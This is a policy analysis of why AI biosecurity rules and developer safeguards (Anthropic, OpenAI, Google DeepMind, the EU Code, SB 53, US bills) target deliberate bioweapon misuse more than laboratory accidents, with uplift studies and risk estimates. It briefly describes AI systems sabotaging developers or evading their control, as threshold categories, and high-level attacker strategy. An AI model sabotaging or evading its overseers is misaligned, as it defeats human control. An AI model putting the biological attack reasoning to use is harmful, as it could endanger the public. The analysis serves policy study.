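# Why AI Biosecurity Policy and Developer Safeguards Concentrate on Malicious Misuse

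## Biosafety, biosecurity and where AI comes in

A laboratory that works with dangerous microbes can cause harm by accident, as when a worker catches an infection or lets an organism out of the building. Someone can also deliberately use the organism, or the knowledge of how to handle it, to harm people. AI affects both risks because it speeds up biological research and opens it to people who could not have done it before. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes existing assessments of AI's biological risks as largely about intentional misuse, and government policy and AI companies' safeguards have the same emphasis. There are several competing explanations. Attackers may be the greater danger, or misuse may be the part of the problem that AI companies can control and test for. The emphasis may also come from the history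 of the institutions involved, the psychology of blame, or the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

### Preventing accidents and preventing theft

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous biological agents or their accidental release. For example, technicians open tubes of live virus inside a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps people from inhaling the droplets. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of biological agents, equipment and knowledge. An example is the lock on the freezer where the tubes are stored. Neither safeguard protects against both theft by an employee and an accident by an authorised technician.

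The best-known biosafety scale grades laboratories from one to four according to the organisms they handle. The bioethicist Resnik (2024) describes the lowest and highest levels in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. At level 1, where people work with benign organisms such as *E. coli*, washable surfaces and ordinary good practice are enough. At level 4, the level for Ebola, people work in an isolated unit, may wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and go through decontamination on the way out. Biosecurity in the United States relies on a list of select agents, 68 kinds of pathogen and toxin whose possession and transfer federal law restricts.

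Many measures serve both biosafety and biosecurity, and the clearest example is a freezer inventory. *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists inventory control among the elements that the two fields share. If an audit finds one tube fewer than the records show, the laboratory has to find out whether someone stole it, mislaid it or threw it out with the ordinary rubbish. WHO suggests that two employees remove material from the inventory together to reduce errors. The rule also makes theft by one person harder.

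The two aims can also conflict. In an emergency, someone has to decide whether securing the site comes before containing the organism. After an accident, publishing the lessons helps other laboratories avoid a repeat, but a security rule may forbid it. The two fields also assess risk differently. In biosafety, risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. For biosecurity risks, WHO allows assessors to disregard likelihood and consider mainly the consequences. An assessor who does that will tend to rank a rare and terrible theft above a common and mild infection, whatever the expected harm of each. That ranking may still be right, because much of the expected harm may lie in rare outcomes such as a severe pandemic, which risk analysts call the catastrophic tail. But an accident can also cause a pandemic, since a contagious virus spreads in the same way however it got out.

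In WHO's glossary, "accident" includes theft through negligence, and "misuse" includes any departure from established protocols. The debate about AI mostly uses both words more narrowly. Misuse is the use of AI or biology by someone who intends harm. A laboratory accident is an unintended infection, spill or escape during biological work, whatever the work is for. An unintended infection inside a secret weapons programme therefore counts as an accident, even though the people working there are preparing for an attack.

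### Research that could help or harm

Legitimate research whose results could be used for good or harm is usually called dual-use research. One of Resnik's examples is the reconstruction of the extinct 1918 influenza virus, which let scientists study a historically deadly pathogen but also brought it back into existence.

Gain-of-function research is the most disputed kind. Taken literally, the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or enhanced property, including much harmless biotechnology. The dispute concerns work that makes pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, and WHO uses the term only in that narrower sense. Researchers do this work to learn how a pandemic might begin, but they could create a pathogen capable of causing one. It could escape by infecting a lab worker, or someone could steal it, so WHO treats this research as a matter of both biosafety and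 biosecurity.

Dual use makes intent hard for outsiders to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), disclosed five cases in which it had stopped people from using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives. A virologist and someone posing as one can look much the same in a chat log, and either could also accidentally infect themselves.

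### Three ways AI enters biological work

AI reaches the laboratory mainly through general-purpose models, biological design tools and automated science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, distinguishes these three routes in its *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024).

The general-purpose models are the chatbots that most people know. A biologist can ask one to summarise papers, plan an experiment, or work out why an experiment failed. Such troubleshooting long required years of lab experience. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite a test of specialised virology troubleshooting on which the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. They add that a good score on written questions does not show that anyone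 could carry out a whole experiment. A chatbot could help an attacker get past failures that would otherwise have ended the project. It could also contribute to an accident by helping a well-meaning beginner reach the stage of live experiments without the safety habits taught in supervised training. Bad advice is another hazard. WHO noted in 2024 that language models too often made up their answers, which could mislead anyone who relied on them.

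Specialised design models learn from protein or genome sequences, much as a chatbot learns from prose, and they propose new sequences. Researchers have used two of them, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone designing a new human pathogen with AI and then building and testing it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, notes that an AI design is a digital prediction and harms nobody until someone physically produces it. A design model could help an attacker by proposing an agent worse than those found in nature. It could also contribute to an accident if well-meaning researchers used it to make an organism whose behaviour nobody has observed, because they would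 not know how much containment it needs.

Who can use these tools also matters. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 leading tools in detail and classed some as potentially dangerous. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone can run them without a company monitoring their use. Participants in a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that chatbots increase the number of people who can attempt biological work, while design tools may expand what sophisticated actors can do.

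In a laboratory run partly by software, a program plans the experiment, robots move the liquids, and the results go back to the program, which may choose what to try next. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reported that AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through more than 11,000 experimental steps. At the American company Ginkgo Bioworks, robots have replaced laboratory benches. Its co-founder Reshma Shetty told Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, that it was strange to see a notebook entry written by an AI model for the first time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update to an assessment by an international group of experts, said that automation can cut the time for some experiments from months to hours.

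An automated laboratory could do skilled work that an attacker cannot, and it could contribute to an accident by repeating a fault through many runs before anyone notices. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the second possibility early, warning that advanced automated laboratories could inherit the failures long seen in other complex automated systems (CNAS, 2024). So far this is mostly a projection. The robotic demonstrations that Chan and colleagues review assembled DNA, grew cells and ran chemical reactions, but none handled a dangerous pathogen.

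These routes are also merging. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, expects AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to coordinate several biological tools, from experimental planning to laboratory automation. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, worried in an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity* that AI would lower the barriers to making very dangerous biological constructs. He left open whether accidents or deliberate misuse would follow.

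### Measuring and limiting the help

Uplift is the term for how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as textbooks and a search engine. The comparison is essential because, as CSET points out, people could cause biological harm before chatbots existed.

In studies so far, AI has helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks of the kind virologists do, though those with access got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does increase what novices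 can do, but mainly on digital tasks, and that hands-on skill is still a substantial barrier. They cite critics who think such studies overstate that barrier. Much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025, so the laboratory result may be out of date.

The idea of uplift applies to users whatever their intent. If a model makes a malicious user more capable, that user becomes more dangerous. If it makes an honest user more capable, accidents could become more or less likely, since good advice may prevent a spill, but people with new abilities may take on harder and riskier work.

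Policy documents usually focus on how much AI could help someone develop weapons. They group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN, and a 2023 US executive order called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to CBRN threats. Developers' safeguards start from a similar concern. These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block those flagged as dangerous. Another safeguard, managed access, limits stronger biological capabilities to users whose identity, institution or purpose the company has checked. These checks provide some evidence of a user's honesty but very little about whether the user's safety cabinet works, which is presumably why GovAI proposes requiring biosafety certification for access to the riskiest capabilities.

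### Accident, misuse and structure

AI risk researchers distinguish accidents from attacks differently than biologists do. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a Lawfare essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use of AI by people, most clearly when they are malicious. An accident is an AI system behaving in a way that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division left out a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act. This can happen even if the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it.

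Their clearest example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators then found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive car would compare badly with competitors' and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better vision would not have prevented the death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

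The word "accident" needs care when this scheme is applied to biology. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about disinfection and a technician falls ill, that is both a laboratory accident and an AI accident. But suppose an AI helps a small laboratory double the number of experiments it runs, and a tired technician pricks a finger. This is a laboratory accident, but the AI has not malfunctioned, and in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms its contribution is structural. GovAI worries mainly about this second kind of case, because AI is likely to increase the volume and speed of biological work and bring in more people with more ambitious plans. CNAS adds that heavy investment may create competition that puts speed ahead of safety. Discussions of AI may overlook laboratory accidents partly because a developer looking for accidents will look for malfunctions in its own model, and cases of this kind don't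 involve any.

Negligence fits awkwardly into either scheme. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk ("x-risk") on the forum LessWrong, placed negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that, at least for products, calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, he noted. Many cases in biology may fall into this middle ground. GovAI describes "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work with dangerous materials at or beyond the edge of normal safety rules.

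A biological accident and a biological attack can share most of the same steps. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* traces a path from funding, materials and physical handling to release and exposure, which can result from intentional deployment or an accidental breach of containment. Most people writing rules for AI in biology started with deliberate release, though they could have started with accidents. This raises the question of whether the focus on misuse reflects the risk or what is easy and familiar.

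## What current rules and safeguards cover

A document can easily include accidents in its definition of a risk but set out tests and safeguards that concern only attackers. So it helps to read both the definition and the threshold for action in each document.

The most detailed documents come from AI companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a published frontier safety policy by December 2025. Such a policy describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the strongest public models, all have one.

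### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemistry and biology. Both have "weapons production" in their titles, and neither mentions accidents. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain weapons and deploy them. The higher one concerns new weapons with effects at least as severe as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

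Other parts of Anthropic's policy cover harm that nobody intended, but there the source of the harm is the AI itself. One threshold covers AI systems that might sabotage their developers or other institutions. Another covers AI that dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams, which comes close to GovAI's worry about the volume and pace of biological work. But Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and for now it evaluates only AI research. Anthropic does present the policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it addresses other concerns elsewhere.

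OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its biological and chemical category as a model's ability to speed up research and open it to more people, including through help with laboratory work. This definition does not mention attackers. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what tools offered in 2021, to "create known biological or chemical threats". The harm OpenAI associates with this threshold, however, is more frequent "terror events by non-state actors", and the remedies are tighter security and safeguards against misuse.

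The "Critical" threshold is more ambiguous because it could also cover accidents. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or by running laboratory equipment that makes a dangerous agent with no human involved. A model could meet the first condition by helping a well-intentioned virologist, whose laboratory could then leak the agent. OpenAI warns of millions of deaths at this level without saying that an attack would cause them. It would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, and the halt would protect against accidents too. Still, OpenAI calls the agent a "threat" and gives no sign of having accidents in mind.

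Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places CBRN risks in a chapter called "Misuse", which the company defines as threat actors using its models to cause harm. The main threshold is help to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Its place in the misuse chapter excludes accidents, such as a virus escaping from a poorly equipped laboratory, although its wording alone would cover them. A lower threshold, added in April 2026, refers explicitly to "CBRN attacks". When judging whether its safeguards are adequate, the company may consider the history of related events, and it gives attempted misuse as an example. Google DeepMind recognises structural risk, the category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe added to accidents and misuse, but applies it to AI research and not to biology.

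These policies set such a high threshold for harm that they would leave out most laboratory accidents even if they treated accidents and attacks alike. OpenAI's framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A single technician's infection or a single poisoning falls far short of that. An accidental outbreak that became a disaster could meet the threshold, but the companies leave it out because of its cause.

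In practice, the safeguards cover somewhat more than the thresholds do. A classifier responds mainly to what a user asks for, so one that blocks instructions for enhancing a virus will block them for a careless amateur as well as an attacker. But Anthropic's protections include classifier exemptions for trusted users. These users probably include people who work with real pathogens, so this incidental protection against accidents may be weakest for the people whose mistakes could do the most harm.

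### The European Union's "attacks or accidents"

The clearest exception to the focus on malicious misuse is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that deals with the most capable models. It lists four risks that companies must always consider, the first of which is "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". CSET explains that the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act.

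The next sentence of the Code narrows the idea. The risk includes lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", or increasing the potential impact, in the design, release or use of "related weapons or materials". One could stretch the second half of that sentence to cover accidents, since a larger impact doesn't require malice and "materials" is broader than "weapons". But the Code gives no example of a biological accident.

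The rest of the chapter covers both accidents and misuse. "Major accidents" are the first example in a list that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. Possible sources of risk include invented information, unreliable performance, control of physical systems, and use of a model for jobs it cannot do well, any of which could contribute to a laboratory accident. But the Code pairs CBRN capabilities with "weapon acquisition or proliferation", and testers must be at least as good as "misuse actors" at drawing out what a model can do. Testers must also reproduce the conditions in which people are expected to use the model. This allows for a study of biologists doing legitimate work, but the CBRN entry does not require one.

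How companies have used the phrase "attacks or accidents" is perhaps the best evidence of how much it matters. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the European and Californian rules. The document repeats the phrase in its definition of CBRN risk, but its risk tiers measure help with "weapons and threat development". The middle tier is the old novice threshold almost word for word, so adding accidents to the definition did not change the test. OpenAI says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI's public explanation, also describes the danger as misuse, whether by people with minimal expertise or by highly skilled ones.

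Anthropic summarised the Code as requiring companies to assess catastrophic risks, particularly those from CBRN "weapons", and left out accidents. METR's model policy for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), keeps the full phrase, so other companies may yet adopt that wording.

The Code also applies to very few organisations. The chairs who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this chapter. A university group that releases a specialised protein-design model has no such duties, and neither does a laboratory that makes the proteins designed with it.

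### American law and policy

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, created what Anthropic calls the country's first safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving one of several listed model actions will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The listed action that concerns biology is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

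If an AI model helps a team with vaccine research and a modified virus escapes and kills thousands of people, the death toll is far above the minimum in SB 53, but this is not a catastrophic risk under the law because there is no weapon. If the same virus leaked from a secret weapons programme that the model had helped, that might well count, even though nobody meant to release anything, because the definition depends on whether there was a weapon and not on how it got out. On that reading, SB 53 covers biological accidents when the people responsible were preparing an attack.

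Another item on the list covers what a model does without meaningful human oversight, but only if the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An AI agent that ran a robotic laboratory carelessly and let a pathogen escape would be hard to fit under any of those. The last item covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so it would apply only if the agent had done that first.

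Members of Congress have borrowed much of this language. In July 2026 Representative Lori Trahan put forward the FRONTIER Act. The bill text from her office, *The Frontier Act* (2026), has the same minimum toll and covers assistance "in the development or release" of a weapon if that assistance is not publicly available. Her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out extra duties for companies based on their revenue and AI spending. These tiers do not include laboratories as such.

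CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that every US bill it examined covered CBRN risks and defined catastrophe by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The "single incident" requirement also limits what counts. If AI led to a few more infections in each of several hundred laboratories, the total harm might be large, but no single incident would qualify. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a federal draft called the Great American AI Act left this requirement out.

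*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills that were before Congress by early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That provision could apply if an AI agent botched a robotic experiment. It would be much harder to apply to a mistake by a tired technician in a laboratory that had doubled its workload with AI's help, because the model would have done what its users wanted. The effect of any of these bills would depend a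 good deal on which biological tests the regulator chose.

The short biosecurity section of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan warns that AI could open new ways for "malicious actors" to synthesise harmful pathogens. Under the plan, federally funded institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Suppliers would share data to catch fraudulent or malicious customers, and federal agencies would evaluate AI models for national security risks. Unlike the other documents here, the plan addresses laboratories, but it treats them as customers, so a laboratory with a valid account and poor containment would pass the check. The administration addressed accidents in dangerous research separately, in a May 2025 executive order on biological research.

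The table gives the result for each text.

| Document | Date | Whose conduct it addresses | Do biological accidents count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic, with recommendations for other developers | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | April 2025 | OpenAI | No, though the "Critical" threshold could fit one |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | OpenAI | In the definition, not in the thresholds |
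| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | April 2026 | Google DeepMind | No |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | July 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | In the definition, without an example |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | Frontier developers | Only if a weapon is involved |
| White House, AI Action Plan (biosecurity) | July 2025 | Federally funded institutions, DNA suppliers, federal agencies | No |
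| Office of Rep. Trahan, FRONTIER Act, first text | July 2026 | Frontier developers | Only if a weapon is involved |

### The renamed institutes

In 2025 two governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced in February at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It added a team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

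In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. These reasons had little to do with attackers, but the new centre would concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

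The new names are weak evidence that governments dropped biological accidents to focus on attacks. The "safety" in the old names meant the safety of AI systems, not biosafety. It covered unreliable or uncontrollable models and, in some people's minds, biased ones. Officials were distancing themselves from arguments about bias and speech in one country and about regulation in the other, and neither government mentioned laboratory accidents as something it was dropping. In their announcements, both governments kept the risk of deliberate biological attacks, apparently because it was the easiest biological risk to present as a matter of national security.

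### Where accidents do appear

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Tom Inglesby directs, describes the biological harm that AI might cause as "accidental or deliberate". Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues also address both kinds of harm in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), which starts from biologists' long effort to limit research that could lead to serious outbreaks "through accident or misuse". They propose that evaluators prioritize capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test for them before release, while there is still time for biosafety or biosecurity measures.

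This approach works backwards from the outbreak. If a model can help make a virus more transmissible, that matters whether the user is a terrorist or a well-meaning researcher with a faulty glove box. The developers instead ask what an attacker still lacks. Both approaches may lead to much the same test, but they suggest different remedies. A developer worried about attackers checks who the user is, while one worried about outbreaks would also want to know where the work will take place.

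These two exceptions are not really independent, since Inglesby is one of the paper's authors, and neither is binding. The European Code has more force, as a recognised way to comply with a law, but it covers accidents only through a single word in a definition. None of the eight texts in the table sets a threshold for accidental harm or requires a developer to ask about a user's containment. The definitions mostly concern misuse, and the thresholds concern it almost exclusively, at least among the leading American developers and in the laws written for them.

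That finding concerns only AI governance. Broader biological policy already includes laboratory safety rules. The US select agent regulations, for instance, require a registered laboratory to have a biosafety plan as well as a security plan. Someone drafting AI policy could reasonably assume that existing rules covered spills and needle pricks. That assumption is most reliable for established laboratories that work with listed organisms. It is less reliable for GovAI's "grey zone" of hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, and for a newly designed virus that may not be on any list.

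## The argument that attackers cause the worst outcomes

The simplest explanation for the focus on misuse is that attackers could do far more damage than any accident. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the best-known advocates of this view, borrows a saying from computer security: "any system vulnerable to accidents is helpless against deliberate attack". In an interview for Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he reasoned that COVID-19 must have been natural or accidental, because a deliberate release would have been worse.

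The argument combines the claim that attacks are a greater danger than accidents with the claim that AI adds more to the danger of attacks than to the danger of accidents. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

### Why rare disasters dominate the total

Expected harm is how often something happens multiplied by how much damage it does each time. An event that comes once a century and kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year it kills nobody.

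Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argued that the few worst cases account for most of the expected deaths from biological attacks. They relied on earlier work that found that casualties from terrorism and war follow a power law. In chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely, at any scale. Each tenfold range of death tolls therefore contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. If the worst possible attack killed a billion people, attacks that killed more than 100 million would account for about two thirds of all expected deaths.

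Terrorism casualties are also concentrated in a few attacks, though on a smaller scale. Most American terrorism deaths occurred on 11 September 2001. Most terrorism injuries in Japan in recent decades came from a single attack by Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult that turned to nerve gas after failing to make biological weapons.

Estimating the risk of human extinction from the record of past attacks requires a very long extrapolation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and calculated that about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. But their power law assumes that every attack kills someone, and most recorded biological attacks killed nobody. No one knows whether the same ratio holds for attacks a million times larger than any on record. They offer their figures only as order-of-magnitude guesses, and *Exaggerating the risks*, a critical series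 of blog posts, finds little credible support even for those. The series also disputes a much higher estimate in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, compared with 1 in 10,000 from natural ones.

Even if these numbers are accurate, they include accidents as well as attacks. Ord compares engineered pandemics with natural ones, and an engineered virus can escape by accident. In *Future risks* (2020), the part of the book about pandemics, he warns of misuse by states and small groups but also wants safeguards against accidental release.

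One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models starts from an estimate of accident risk. In 2015 Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed gain-of-function research, estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in American work on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. It judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the range to include misuse, so accidents account for half of the risk in their model. They then multiplied the result by four to cover research in other countries.

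The possibility of a catastrophe is therefore a good reason to worry more about pandemics than about minor accidents such as needle pricks. It is a reason to worry more about attackers than about laboratories only if attackers are more likely to start a pandemic or would start a worse one.

### What an attacker can choose

An accident releases whatever the laboratory is working on, but an attacker can pick the agent. Some biologists think that evolution makes natural pathogens trade contagiousness against deadliness. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, suggested that AI design tools might overcome that trade-off. In his 2021 testimony to Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt called enhancing a virus a full-scale and uncertain research project. He thought attackers had an easier option,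 because someone with a list of natural viruses capable of causing pandemics could do severe damage by releasing many of them.

An attacker can also choose where an outbreak begins and could start it in several airports, whereas a laboratory escape starts in one place. Esvelt told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. The most ambitious plans for new vaccines allow 100 days for development and approval, which would be too slow for a virus that spreads that fast, and several starting points would leave even less time.

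Several diseases at once may be even worse than one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to the Native American peoples, who had no immunity to European diseases and often faced more than one at a time. The Western Abenaki, for example, lost an estimated 98% of their population.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who built a weapon capable of causing extinction would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures. This assumption is reasonable, but it is not a finding. An attacker who fails can also learn from the failure and try again, whereas a laboratory normally stops work after a serious accident and looks for the fault.

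This argument depends on there being people who want mass death. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt argued that powerful states have little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and kills indiscriminately, and that extremists want something to threaten people with. He worries most about "zealots", who would seek such an agent in order to use it and whom he thinks nobody can deter. His examples include Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent mail bombs in the hope of bringing down industrial civilisation. Esvelt estimates that there are more than a thousand zealots. He does not think such a catastrophe is especially likely, but he compares it to a large nuclear war, where even a tiny chance is too much.

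### What AI adds

A separate argument for concentrating on misuse is that AI could increase the risk from attacks more than the risk from accidents, even if the two were equally dangerous before AI. If AI makes existing laboratories faster, they run more experiments, and accidents increase roughly in proportion. But a would-be attacker without the necessary skill poses no biological danger, and enough help from AI could give that person a real chance of success.

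Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. Its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained as a virologist, but Sandbrink recounts that one explanation for the cult's failure is that he did not understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. Endo also failed to turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, even though he had written protocols to follow. An AI tutor might have helped with both problems, though Sandbrink acknowledges that Aum failed for other reasons too.

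Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, put numbers on the argument. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti's model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with enough education and money to try;
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
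- the share who could get past screening and the police;
- the share who would want to do it in a given year;
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic;
- the number of people the epidemic would kill.

AI mainly changes the second factor. In Righetti's scenario, it coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan. About 150,000 laboratory biologists have doctorates, and the share of them who could make a virus rises from 20% to 40%, which adds 30,000 capable people. About 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and the share of them who could do it rises from 1% to 11%, which adds two million. Almost all the newly capable people are therefore novices, which is why so many evaluations measure how much a model can help someone with little training.

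Righetti estimates that without further safeguards, the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure). If AI also helped discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and estimated a somewhat smaller rise in the chance of an epidemic, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

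A larger survey found a similar increase. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the experts put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with both safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

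Recent statements from security organisations make the same argument without the calculations. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that tools that speed up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make biological weapons. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites as evidence trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a frontier model. RAND, an American research organisation, published nine proposed measures against AI-enabled attacks in August 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported RAND's view that AI widens the range of potential attackers, from lone wolves to state-backed groups.

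Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this has gone. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also from RAND, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Steph Guerra, lead author of the August 2026 report, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

Long-range forecasts are of limited help in comparing attacks with accidental escapes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives results from a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance that, by 2100, a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Their estimates for engineered and non-engineered pathogens were close, and neither category separates attacks from escapes.

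| Source | Event | Chance without added AI help | Chance with it | Attacks only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from Gryphon's figures | Global pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens, or from its misuse | 0.016% to 0.8% a year | Not estimated | No, half is accidents |
| Righetti | Lone-wolf epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1.0% a year | Yes |
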